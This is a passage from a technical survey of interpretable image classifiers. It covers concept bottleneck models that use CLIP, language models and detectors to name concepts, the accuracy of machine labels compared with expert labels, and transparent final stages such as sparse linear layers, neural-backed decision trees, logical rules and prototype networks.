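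If the concepts leave out information the task requires, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second predictor that works directly from f(x). Named concepts don't explain the part of the answer that comes through this side channel.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, makes it possible to score concepts without any example images. It has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. The score of image x for a concept described by the text t is

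s(x, t) = E_I(x) · E_T(t),

where E_I and E_T are the two encoders and the dot multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The table shows two photographs and three concepts with invented vectors of three numbers each. Real ones have hundreds.

| | Vector | Crow photo (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Gull photo (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black wings" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "a beak" | (0.80, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.77 | 0.86 |
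| "grey back" | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.17 | 0.94 |

Suppose the second stage computes the "crow" total as 0.7 times the first score plus 0.3 times the second score, and the "gull" total as 0.3 times the second score plus 0.7 times the third. The crow photo then gets totals of 0.79 for "crow" and 0.35 for "gull".

These CLIP scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.77 for "a beak" doesn't mean there is a 77% chance that the image shows one. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) rescales each concept's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the training images. This makes them easier to compare, but the highest-scoring image for each concept then gets a 1, even if the concept appears in none of the images. The scores of related concepts also tend to rise and fall together, so a high score for "black wings" may partly reflect a black tail.

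Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP's text vectors as concept directions, taking the concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". Accuracy was higher than with directions fitted to labelled images, rising from 77.7% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.0% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100. The text versions also used more concepts (206 and 527, compared with 170), which may explain part of the gain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma.

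A language model can propose concepts that a general database lacks. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for 500 sentences about each class. A smaller model split the sentences into short phrases, and a program deleted any class names. Their system, LaBo, then picks a fixed number of phrases per class by maximising

α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(c₁, c₂).

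The first sum runs over the selected phrases. D(c) is high when phrase c matches images of a few classes much better than the rest, so "has feathers" scores low when all the classes are birds. The second sum runs over all the candidates c₁ for the class and adds up each one's similarity φ to the closest selected phrase c₂. This keeps the program from choosing ten versions of "black wings". The weights α and β balance the two sums.

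LaBo uses the CLIP scores directly as its concepts and trains only the weights of the second stage. The weight linking a phrase to a class starts higher if GPT-3 produced the phrase for that class. This initialization helps most when training images are scarce. With one image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, ahead of a linear probe on the same encoder. Human annotators found the concepts largely understandable, visual and factual. Their judgments support using the phrases to describe a class, but don't show that CLIP scores the phrases correctly for a given image.

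Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP only during training, so that the first stage can be built on any encoder. They ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then removes every concept that

- is longer than 30 characters;
- is too similar to the name of a class;
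- nearly duplicates another concept;
- gets low CLIP scores even on the training images that match it best.

Next, they compute the CLIP score of every training image for every remaining concept. A linear layer on top of the chosen encoder learns to reproduce the pattern of scores. For concept i, let q be the layer's outputs over all training images and p the CLIP scores, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

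sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

with every entry cubed separately. Cubing makes the strongest matches dominate. An image two standard deviations above average in both lists contributes 64 times as much to the top line as an image one standard deviation above average. After training, the team drops every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a limit they chose by hand.

The finished bird model has 211 concepts and classifies 74.3% of the photographs correctly without using any of the human attribute labels. However, the check on its concepts is circular, because CLIP supplies the target scores and the 0.45 limit only tests whether the new layer agrees with CLIP. If CLIP gives photographs high scores for "webbed feet" because they show water, the layer learns to detect water and still passes the test.

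Oikarinen and colleagues designed the cubed similarity, but matching units to words through CLIP comes from earlier work on naming the units of existing networks. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) takes a network, a set of images and a list of words, and gives each unit the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's activity over the images. Label-Free training reverses this order, fixing the word first and then adjusting the unit to match it.

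### Concepts located by an object detector

A language model can also propose concepts that no picture shows. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" among the concepts of the Label-Free model. Their own method requires an object detector to find each concept somewhere in the image:

1. GPT-3-style prompts produce a list of visual features for each class, as in the Label-Free method.
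2. For each training image, the detector Grounding DINO receives the list for that image's class. It returns boxes, each with a concept and a confidence value.
3. A program discards boxes below a confidence threshold, along with any concept that then has no box in any image.
4. Each image gets a 1 for every concept with a remaining box and a 0 for all the others.
5. A linear layer on a chosen encoder learns to predict these labels. Some training images are cropped to a single box and labelled with that box's concept alone, which teaches the layer to look at the right part of the picture.

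A person can check these labels more easily than a CLIP score, because the box shows which part of the image the detector labelled as the grey back. When each class could use only about five concepts, the method was at least 4.27% more accurate than earlier methods on five benchmarks. But a detector can't draw a box around a concept that has no specific location in the image, such as a relation between objects or an overall mood.

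Step 2 also leaks the class label into the concept labels. If "grey back" is listed only for gulls, the detector never checks for it in a photograph of a crow, so every crow gets a 0 whatever its back looks like. Learning the concept is then nearly the same as learning the class. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a version that searches every image for every concept. Its accuracy on birds was substantially lower than that of the original, which had performed nearly as well as an opaque network even with random words as concepts. The exhaustive search also takes a lot of computation, by their estimate about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet.

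### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

The methods so far begin with words and then look for matching features. A sparse autoencoder makes it possible to begin with the features. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. If a is an encoder's output for one image, the hidden layer h and the reconstruction â are

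h = ReLU(W_E (a − b) + b_E) and â = W_D h + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and the constants b. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |hⱼ|,

averaged over the images. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most hidden units to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer units active.

Individual units in an ordinary network often respond to several unrelated things. The sparsity penalty encourages the autoencoder to represent each recurring pattern with its own unit, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can recognise the pattern. The bird autoencoder of De Santis and colleagues has 512 hidden units, and an average of fewer than eight are active per image.

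Each unit still needs a name. Discover-then-Name, a 2024 method by Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, trains the autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors. Each hidden unit's column of weights in W_D gives a direction in CLIP's space, and the method names the unit after the text whose vector is closest to that direction. No person or language model checks the result. In the comparison by De Santis and colleagues, the method's explanation for a photograph of a bridegroom included "bridal" and "couple", but also "bejing". The two concepts it listed for a melanoma diagnosis were "magnesium" and "ted".

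De Santis and colleagues treat a name as a guess that needs testing. Their method works with any trained encoder:

1. Train the autoencoder and remove units that are rarely active and hardly affect the original network's predictions.
2. Show GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, ten pictures that activate a unit strongly and ten that don't, with the relevant regions highlighted. GPT-4.1 proposes a short name, and a program merges names that mean almost the same.
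3. Have GPT-4.1 judge whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 images, half of which activate the unit. It sees 25 at a time, next to 25 reference pictures.
4. Train a new first stage on those judgements, ignoring every combination of image and concept that GPT-4.1 did not label.
5. Train a sparse linear second stage on the predicted concepts.

Because of step 4, the final model's concepts follow the hidden units' names rather than what the units respond to. If GPT-4.1 names a unit "long tail" but the unit responds to twigs, the new first stage still learns from pictures that GPT-4.1 labeled as showing long tails.

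Labelling each concept cost 14 cents, and naming it cost 2 cents. The bird model has 278 concepts, so labelling and naming them cost about $44. Labelling alone cost about $370 for the ImageNet model's 2,648 concepts.

The bird collection also has labels from crowdworkers. On 293 attributes, with 25 photographs for each, GPT-4.1 agreed with these labels 65.9% of the time when given only the name and 69.5% when given reference pictures too, compared with 50% for random guessing. Showing it one photograph at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the ImageNet cost to $9,250. The crowdworkers also make mistakes, so these figures probably understate GPT-4.1's accuracy.

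In another test, De Santis and colleagues replaced five of the 25 reference pictures with pictures of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the concept in 23.2% of images that showed only that other attribute, and in 19.8% of ordinary images without the concept. The difference was not statistically significant, so bad reference pictures seem to do little harm. But an error rate of one in five on ordinary images is high for labels that define the concepts.

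With about five concepts accounting for each decision, this bird model reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the detector-based model with exhaustive search, 58.1% for the Label-Free model, and 48.1% for the better of two Discover-then-Name models. Discover-then-Name was at a disadvantage because it works only with CLIP, while the other three used an encoder trained on birds.

The results depend heavily on the model that does the naming and labelling. InternVL3.5, an open-weight model, produced vaguer names and more of them merged, leaving 1,768 concepts for ImageNet instead of 2,648. ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8%.

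Related methods differ mainly in how they select and name the features. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) finds concepts with an autoencoder on CLIP vectors and uses a multimodal model to summarise the highest-scoring images for each concept. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses an accurate opaque model to guide the choice of concepts and reports matching that model's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as other annotation-free methods. It does not check whether the evidence for each concept is correct, leaving that for future work.

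### Concept bottlenecks for text

Bottlenecks can also classify documents, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several interpretable language models built for this purpose. In principle, the procedure needs few changes. A text encoder replaces the image encoder, and the first stage scores the text for concepts. For example, it might score a film review for "praises the acting" or "complains about the length". From these scores, a readable second stage predicts whether the review is positive.

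Comparing text with text avoids one weakness of CLIP, whose image and text vectors occupy somewhat different regions of the shared space. Srivastava and colleagues attribute some of the unintended information in CLIP-based concepts to this mismatch. But a text can still be similar to a concept's description when the concept is absent. A review that condemns the acting may get a high score for "praises the acting" because both texts are about acting. Asking a language model a direct question about each review could avoid this mistake, but the model's answers would need the same checks as GPT-4.1's labels for birds.

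### What each method needs and how it checks its names

| Method | What it needs | What it cannot name | Check on the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, from images | About 50 pairs of example images per concept | Concepts without examples, or that the encoder does not represent | People choose the examples |
| LaBo | Class names, GPT-3, CLIP | Details that CLIP represents poorly | People rated the phrases, not the scores |
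| Label-Free | Class names, GPT-3, CLIP, any encoder | Details that CLIP represents poorly | Agreement with CLIP |
| VLG-CBM | Class names, a language model, a detector, any encoder | Anything without a location in the image | A sufficiently confident box |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP, a list of words | Concepts that a user specifies in advance | None beyond the closest word |
| Mechanistic | A trained network, a multimodal model | Concepts the network has not learned | The multimodal model labels about 1,000 images per concept |

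A hospital that wants a model to use its own diagnostic signs can't rely on either autoencoder method, because the network produces the features. The other methods accept a list of signs written by specialists, but in all except the first, a machine determines whether each sign is present.

### Machine labels compared with expert labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well machines make that decision. Every method received the same list of concepts, taken from datasets that already had human labels, so the choice of concepts could not explain a bad result. The tasks were to spot a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes (42 concepts), to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities (39 concepts), and to identify the 200 bird species (112 concepts).

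The team first compared the machines' labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of a machine's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures.

| Labeller | Scenes: precision, recall | Faces: precision, recall | Birds: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
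| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The models did worst on the simplest pictures, even though the concepts there are plain colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial scenes look too different from the images the models were trained on. The bird labels are much better than would be expected from GPT-4.1's 66% to 74% agreement, possibly because the 112 concepts use Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels, which are less noisy than those of individual workers.

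They then trained a bottleneck model with each kind of label. In the next table, "task" is the F1 score for the final answer, and "concepts" is the average area under the ROC curve for the predicted concepts, measured against the human labels.

| Model | Scenes: task, concepts | Faces: task, concepts | Birds: task, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
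| LLaVA labels | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76, 0.31 | 0.97, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.25 |
| Label-Free | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |

Task accuracy is a weak indicator of concept quality. On faces, the Label-Free model has the best task score but much worse concepts than the model with human labels. On birds, VLG-CBM has far better concepts than the Label-Free model but identifies fewer species correctly. A developer who looked only at the final answers would choose the model with the less trustworthy explanations.

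Many of the concept values are below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Taken literally, a value of 0.25 means that images without the concept usually score higher than images with it, and reversing the scores would give 0.75. It would be surprising if so many concepts were scored in reverse, so the ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact values.

Debole and colleagues also measured disentanglement, which is 1 when each predicted concept carries information about only one true concept and 0 when it depends equally on all of them. The models with human labels scored 0.99, 0.74 and 0.75 on the three tasks. Among the models with machine labels, VLG-CBM scored 0.60 on birds, and no other score exceeded 0.39. If the score for "goatee" also encodes lipstick, the effect of correcting it in an intervention is unclear.

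The study's results show that developers need to compare at least a sample of machine labels with human ones before trusting the names. They don't show that machine labels must be poor, because the study used fairly small labelling models and the researchers expect larger ones to do better, at a higher cost.

### An entropy test for a concept set

Labels are checked after someone has chosen the concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test whether the chosen set of concepts is suitable, which needs no training. The test assumes that a suitable set produces a few strong matches per image, while an unsuitable set produces many weak matches of similar strength.

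For each image, the test computes the similarity of every concept to the image with a vision-language model and standardises the results using their mean and standard deviation over the training data. It keeps the 100 highest values c₁ to c₁₀₀, converts them into shares that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

pⱼ = exp(cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ) and H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

H ranges from 0, when one concept has the whole share, to log 100 (4.61), when all 100 concepts have equal shares. The final score is the average over all images. A second version first averages the similarities within each class, to test whether the concepts suit the task, not just the images.

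Tapli and colleagues compared relevant concepts with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law and with 2,500 random strings of letters. The relevant concepts came from GPT-3 for objects and places, and from the human attribute list for birds. These are the results of the first version with a vision-language model called SAIL:

| Concept set | Objects (ImageNet100) | Birds | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
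| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

Raising e to the power of H gives the number of equally strong concepts that would have the same entropy. For objects, this is about 39 with the relevant set, 90 with Roman law and 96 with random strings. For birds, the relevant set spreads its matches over the equivalent of 74 concepts, so the test separates the sets less clearly.

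The separation almost disappears with CLIP, which most of the methods above depend on. For objects, relevant concepts score 4.479 and Roman law scores 4.480. Roman law gets the better score for birds, by 4.422 to 4.456, and for places, by 4.472 to 4.482. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as clear across all the vision-language models they tried, but their figures support this only for SAIL. They do advise judging a concept set separately for each vision-language model.

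Low entropy also doesn't show that the strongest matches are correct. If a model strongly matched "webbed feet" to every bird near water, the entropy would fall and the explanations would be wrong. The test may help reject a plainly unsuitable list when used with SAIL, but only a comparison with labelled images can reveal incorrect matches like these.

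## Transparent models for the second stage

The second stage can add up the first stage's features with weights, test them one after another, apply logical rules to them, or compare them with stored examples. Much of the evidence on these options comes from unnamed features that a network learned by itself. With such features, a reader can follow the calculation but still has to work out what each feature responds to.

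### Sparse linear layers

Most image classifiers already end in a linear layer. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, turns an image into 2,048 features, and its last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of all of them. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this requires about two million weights. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) keeps the rest of the network and replaces this layer with one whose weights are mostly zero.

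They fit the new layer with a method called the elastic net. For a numerical outcome, it minimises

(1/2N) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ·β)² + λ · [ (1 − α)/2 · Σⱼ βⱼ² + α · Σⱼ |βⱼ| ].

Here xᵢ holds the features of example i, yᵢ is its outcome, N is the number of examples, and β holds the weights. When α = 1, the penalty is the LASSO penalty. A smaller α adds a penalty on squared weights, which makes strongly correlated features enter the model together. The solver works through 100 values of λ, starting with one so large that only the constant β₀ remains. This produces a series of layers, from one that uses no features to one that is nearly dense, and the developer chooses among them. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on validation data was within 5% of the best.

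The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last two columns, each layer is limited to its largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text.

| Task | Dense layer | Sparse layer | Dense, largest weights only | Sparse, largest weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 74.03 | 72.24 | 58.46 | 69.78 |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.30 | 77.40 | 83.60 | 77.40 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.51 | 90.37 | 53.10 | 90.37 |
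| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 82.47 | 55.35 | 82.33 |
| Insulting comments | 72.72 | 77.14 | 50.00 | 75.80 |

An accurate sparse layer for ImageNet needs only about 20 features per class. Sparse layers are usually one or two points less accurate than dense ones, although the gap reaches six points for places, and the sparse layer is better at recognising insults. The last two columns also show why a dense layer should not be explained by listing its largest weights, which is a common shortcut. For film reviews, predictions from the dense layer's five largest weights alone are little better than chance.

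Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand the sparse layer better than the dense one. They showed online workers pictures of five features that a layer uses for a class, along with the features' weights, but didn't name the class. The workers then had to pick which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

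The pictures add to the difficulty because those from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. A program generates each one by searching for an image that activates the feature as strongly as possible. Wong and colleagues mainly show pictures from a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because its features look more familiar to people. But with a dense layer, that network reaches only 61.23% accuracy on ImageNet, 13 points lower than the ordinary network.

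The sparse layer also exposed a flaw in a toxic-comment classifier. Its developers had retrained it to stop treating mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, but the sparse layer showed that it now treated them as signs that a comment was harmless. When Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly labelled toxic, 74.4% of the labels changed to non-toxic. The original model with its dense layer made the same mistake on 62.2% of these comments, so the sparse layer did not cause the flaw.

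### Five features per class

Twenty features per class is still a lot to keep in mind. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, aim for five, citing psychological research on how many things people can consider at once. They also limit the total number of features to 50. Their method has three steps:

1. Start from an ordinary trained network.
2. Select 50 of its features and assign exactly five to each class. An optimisation program looks for features that correlate strongly with their classes, differ from one another and respond to a small area of the image. No two classes may have the same five.
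3. Fix the assignment and retrain the network, so that its features adapt to their new roles.

The second stage then has no weights at all. If S_c is the set of five features assigned to class c, the score of the class is

y_c = Σ fⱼ, summed over the features j in S_c.

| ResNet-50 with | Features per class | Features in total | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% | 86.6% |
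| Elastic net | 5 | 1,627 (ImageNet), 809 (birds) | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 74.2% | 85.1% |

With five features per class, the elastic net loses 18 points on ImageNet, while QPM loses two. Much of the difference probably comes from QPM's third step, retraining the network, since the elastic net uses the network's features unchanged. A very small second stage can therefore be accurate if the first stage learns features for it. Earlier methods that also retrain the network but choose the features differently reach 72.7% and 74.3%.

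The limit of 50 features matters as much for readability as the limit of five per class. On ImageNet, each feature has to serve 100 classes on average, so it cannot just detect one class. Without this limit, the model would allow uninformative explanations such as "the score for dalmatian is high because the dalmatian feature is high."

Comparing two classes is also simple, because shared features cancel out. In the model from *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026), Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, so the difference between their scores is the difference between the two remaining features. The remaining feature for Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the species apart. In another case, Norrenbrock and colleagues' model distinguishes Dobermans from Rottweilers only by a feature for the head.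 As a reader of the model could have predicted, it mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph that did not show the head.

Zimmermann and colleagues apply the method without retraining the encoder, DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images. Their model classifies 88.3% of the birds and 94.0% of a collection of car photographs correctly, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for a linear probe. DINOv2's developers report better results for linear probes that use more of the encoder's output. A sum of five features cannot rearrange that output, so Zimmermann's team inserts a small neural network between the encoder and the sum. Accuracy depends heavily on this network, which is opaque, and the final sum is easy to read partly because the difficult work happens before it.

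### Trees on network features

A single decision tree trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 classifies about 30% of the images correctly. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) fitted an ordinary tree to the features of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and it reached 93.97%, one point below the network. But the network had already been trained to separate the same ten classes. With more classes, the tree falls further behind the network, by 11 points on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 12 on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet.

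Two properties of trees help to explain this. In a survey of models that combine trees and networks, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) point out that nodes near the bottom receive only a small part of the training data, and that later decisions cannot correct an earlier mistake. A balanced tree for 100 classes needs about seven decisions per image. If each decision is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole path is right only 70% of the time.

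Wan and colleagues' neural-backed decision tree, or NBDT, avoids both problems by building the tree from the network's own final layer:

1. Take the weights of the final layer. Each class k has a vector w_k with one weight per feature, and its score for an image with features x is w_k·x.
2. Scale the vectors to equal length and cluster them. The program joins the two most similar classes, then repeatedly joins the most similar classes or groups until everything hangs from one root. Each join becomes an inner node of the tree.
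3. Give each inner node the average of the vectors of all the classes below it.
4. At each node, multiply each child's vector by x and convert the results into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(score) by the sum of exp(score) over the children.
5. Multiply the probabilities along the path to each class, and predict the class with the highest product.

Averaging several products gives the same result as taking the product with the average, so the tree needs only the class scores that the network already computes. In the invented example below, these scores are 2.0 for cat, 1.9 for dog, 3.0 for ship and 0 for plane. The average is 1.95 for the animal node and 1.5 for the vehicle node, which gives probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39.

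| Class | Branch | Within the branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Dog | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Ship | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Plane | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Following the more probable branch at each node would lead to "cat". The NBDT predicts "ship" because a probability near 1 at the lower node outweighs the uncertainty at the root. An early mistake therefore need not make the final prediction wrong, but the prediction also depends on every branch, not just the path in the explanation.

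The tree does badly if it simply reuses an ordinary network's weights, because nothing in the network's training separated the inner nodes. Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further with a second loss. For an image of class k, the total is

−β_t · log p_net(k) − ω_t · log p_tree(k),

where p_net is the probability from the ordinary final layer and p_tree is the product from step 5. The weight ω_t starts at zero, because the tree is meaningless while the class vectors are still close to random, and grows during training as β_t shrinks. Every image helps to train the root, but only images of animals train the node that separates cats from dogs, so the loss puts most emphasis on the broad distinctions.

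| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Ordinary tree on its features | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| Oblique tree on its features | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |
| NBDT without the tree loss | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| NBDT | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Network trained with the tree loss, no tree | not given | 76.96% | 66.55% |

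On ImageNet, with a stronger network, the NBDT reached 76.60% and the original network 77.23%. Wan and colleagues conclude that their trees match or outperform modern networks. But the last row of the table shows that the tree loss also improves the network when it runs in the usual way. Compared with that fairer baseline, the tree is equally accurate on CIFAR-100 and about two points less accurate on TinyImageNet.

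The NBDT is less accurate when it follows a single path, as a classic tree does, than when it combines all the branches. With a larger network on TinyImageNet, following one path reduced accuracy from 67.72% to 64.39%.

The NBDT is also less transparent than a tree over curated features. Each of its tests is a weighted sum of all the network's features, as in an oblique tree, so a reader can see a node's probabilities but cannot follow how the node computes them. The tree's size makes it harder still to understand, because joining 1,000 classes two at a time creates 999 inner nodes, although each explanation shows only one path.

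### Whether the node names describe what the nodes compute

Inner nodes don't come with names, so Wan and colleagues name them using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Each node takes the name of the most specific category that covers all the classes below it, so a node above "cat" and "dog" becomes "mammal". The name depends only on those classes, so it would be the same whether the node detected fur, four legs or carpet in the background.

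Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the names as hypotheses. To test one, they collect images from classes the network has never seen, send them through the node, and count how many go to the correct side. On TinyImageNet images, a node named "animal or vehicle" sorted 74.8% correctly. Mapping the ordinary network's predicted classes to the same two categories gave 66.1%. A node named "placental or vertebrate" sorted only 54.9% correctly. That name doesn't describe two separate groups, since placental mammals are vertebrates.

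Some mistakes show what else the nodes respond to. When the network was given photographs from "seashore", a class it had not seen in training, it sent 88% of them to a branch for vehicles in blue surroundings, mostly ending at "ship". The branch had evidently learned to detect water as well as boats. Other nodes group classes by properties for which WordNet has no suitable noun, such as being cylindrical. In a less accurate network, the clustering put frogs, cats and aeroplanes in a group that no sensible name would fit.

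The evidence on whether the trees help people is mixed. In one survey, participants saw three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. They gave 237 correct answers out of 600 when shown the tree's intermediate decisions, compared with 87 when shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Random guessing would give about 200 correct answers, so the tree was only slightly better than chance, although Wan and colleagues call the result an almost threefold improvement over saliency maps. One reason the tree didn't help more is that the survey left out the final decision, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur.

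In another survey, participants classified images too blurred to recognise, with help from both models. They agreed with the tree in 52% of their answers and with the network and its saliency map in 28%, although each model was right on only 30% of the images. The tree's explanations made people more willing to follow it. Wan and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but it could equally lead a doctor or judge to follow wrong predictions.

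### Trees and rules over named concepts

Nodes are easier to name if each one tests a single concept that already has a name. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, trained linear classifiers to detect concepts such as "wheel" and "eyebrow" in the inner layers of ResNet-50, and discarded classifiers that were less than 75% accurate. They then fitted an ordinary decision tree that uses only the presence or absence of each concept.

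For a task with four classes (flower, dog, car and person), a tree of depth five agreed with the network on 91.3% of the images. Deeper trees did little better, and on the full set of eight classes the gains flattened beyond a depth of about ten. These figures measure fidelity, which is how often the tree gives the same answer as the network, not how often it is right. *Cause and Effect* (2021), which builds similar trees, suggests that low fidelity may mean the concepts omit information that the network uses.

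Any such tree can be rewritten as logical rules. Each path is a list of conditions joined by "and", and a class with several paths joins them by "or". In the tree of Chyung and colleagues, a wheel indicates a car, and an eyebrow without a wheel indicates a person. Suppose that every other image shows a dog. The rules are then:

- car: wheel;
- person: eyebrow and not wheel;
- dog: not eyebrow and not wheel.

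The first stage returns scores between 0 and 1. The simplest way to apply the rules to these scores is to count a concept as present if its score is above 0.5. The rules then classify an image that scores 0.45 for "wheel" and 0.55 for "eyebrow" as "person". But a threshold leaves gradient descent without a useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually doesn't change the answer. Neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic, often replace the logical operations with arithmetic, such as 1 − a for "not a" and a·b for "a and b".

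| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Person | 0.55 × (1 − 0.45) | 0.30 |
| Dog | (1 − 0.55) × (1 − 0.45) | 0.25 |

The same rules and scores now give "car", although someone reading the rules literally would have predicted "person". The written rules therefore describe the model completely only if they come with the arithmetic, or if its developers convert the finished model back to thresholds and measure its accuracy in that form. Multiplying the scores also treats the concepts as independent, but eyebrows and wheels rarely appear in the same close-up photograph.

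Rules are easiest to read when a few conditions determine the prediction, as in XpertXAI, the chest X-ray model that predicts diseases with learned rules. They become unwieldy when many weak signs add up. "At least five of these ten signs" is a single test if the model can count, but it takes 252 separate rules if each rule must list five signs joined by "and". TREPAN, a 1990s method for turning neural networks into trees, allowed counts of this kind as tests. Li and colleagues note in their survey that these tests made TREPAN harder to apply to problems with many inputs, and that several later methods went back to ordinary tests. When a prediction depends on many weak signs, a scoring system is usually the better choice because it adds up the evidence directly.

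### Comparison with stored cases

A prototype network explains its decision by pointing to examples. Its encoder describes an image as a grid of vectors, one for each patch. The network also stores a set of prototypes, which are vectors that represent patches of training images, such as the beak of a particular cardinal. ProtoPNet, an influential version from 2019 whose authors include Rudin, scores an image for prototype p by its best match:

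s(p) = max over patches z of log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ).

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between z and p, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. With natural logarithms, a patch at a squared distance of 0.5 scores about 1.1, and one at a squared distance of 4 scores about 0.2. A linear layer then adds up the scores for each class. The reader sees pairs of patches, one from the new image and one from a training image, with the points each pair contributed.

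Rudin cites networks of this kind in support of her claim that interpretability need not cost accuracy on images. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested two later designs against an ordinary ResNet-50, with every model pretrained only on ImageNet:

| Model | Birds | Cars | Features per class (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6% | 92.1% | 2,048 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.5% | 12 |
| ProtoPool | 79.4% | 87.5% | 202 |
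| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 5 |

Both prototype networks lose between four and eight points of accuracy, which shows that the prototype design alone is not enough to preserve it. The results don't refute Rudin's claim for every prototype network, because the team was testing competitors of its own method and could not reproduce ProtoPool's published accuracy, even with pretraining on pictures of plants and animals.

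The number of prototypes affects readability, just as the number of features does in a linear layer. PIP-Net uses only 12 prototypes per class but 731 in total across the bird species, and many of them respond to just one or a few species. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that such a network represents a class in terms of itself. Saying that a bird is a cardinal because part of it looks like part of a cardinal doesn't identify which property of the bird mattered.

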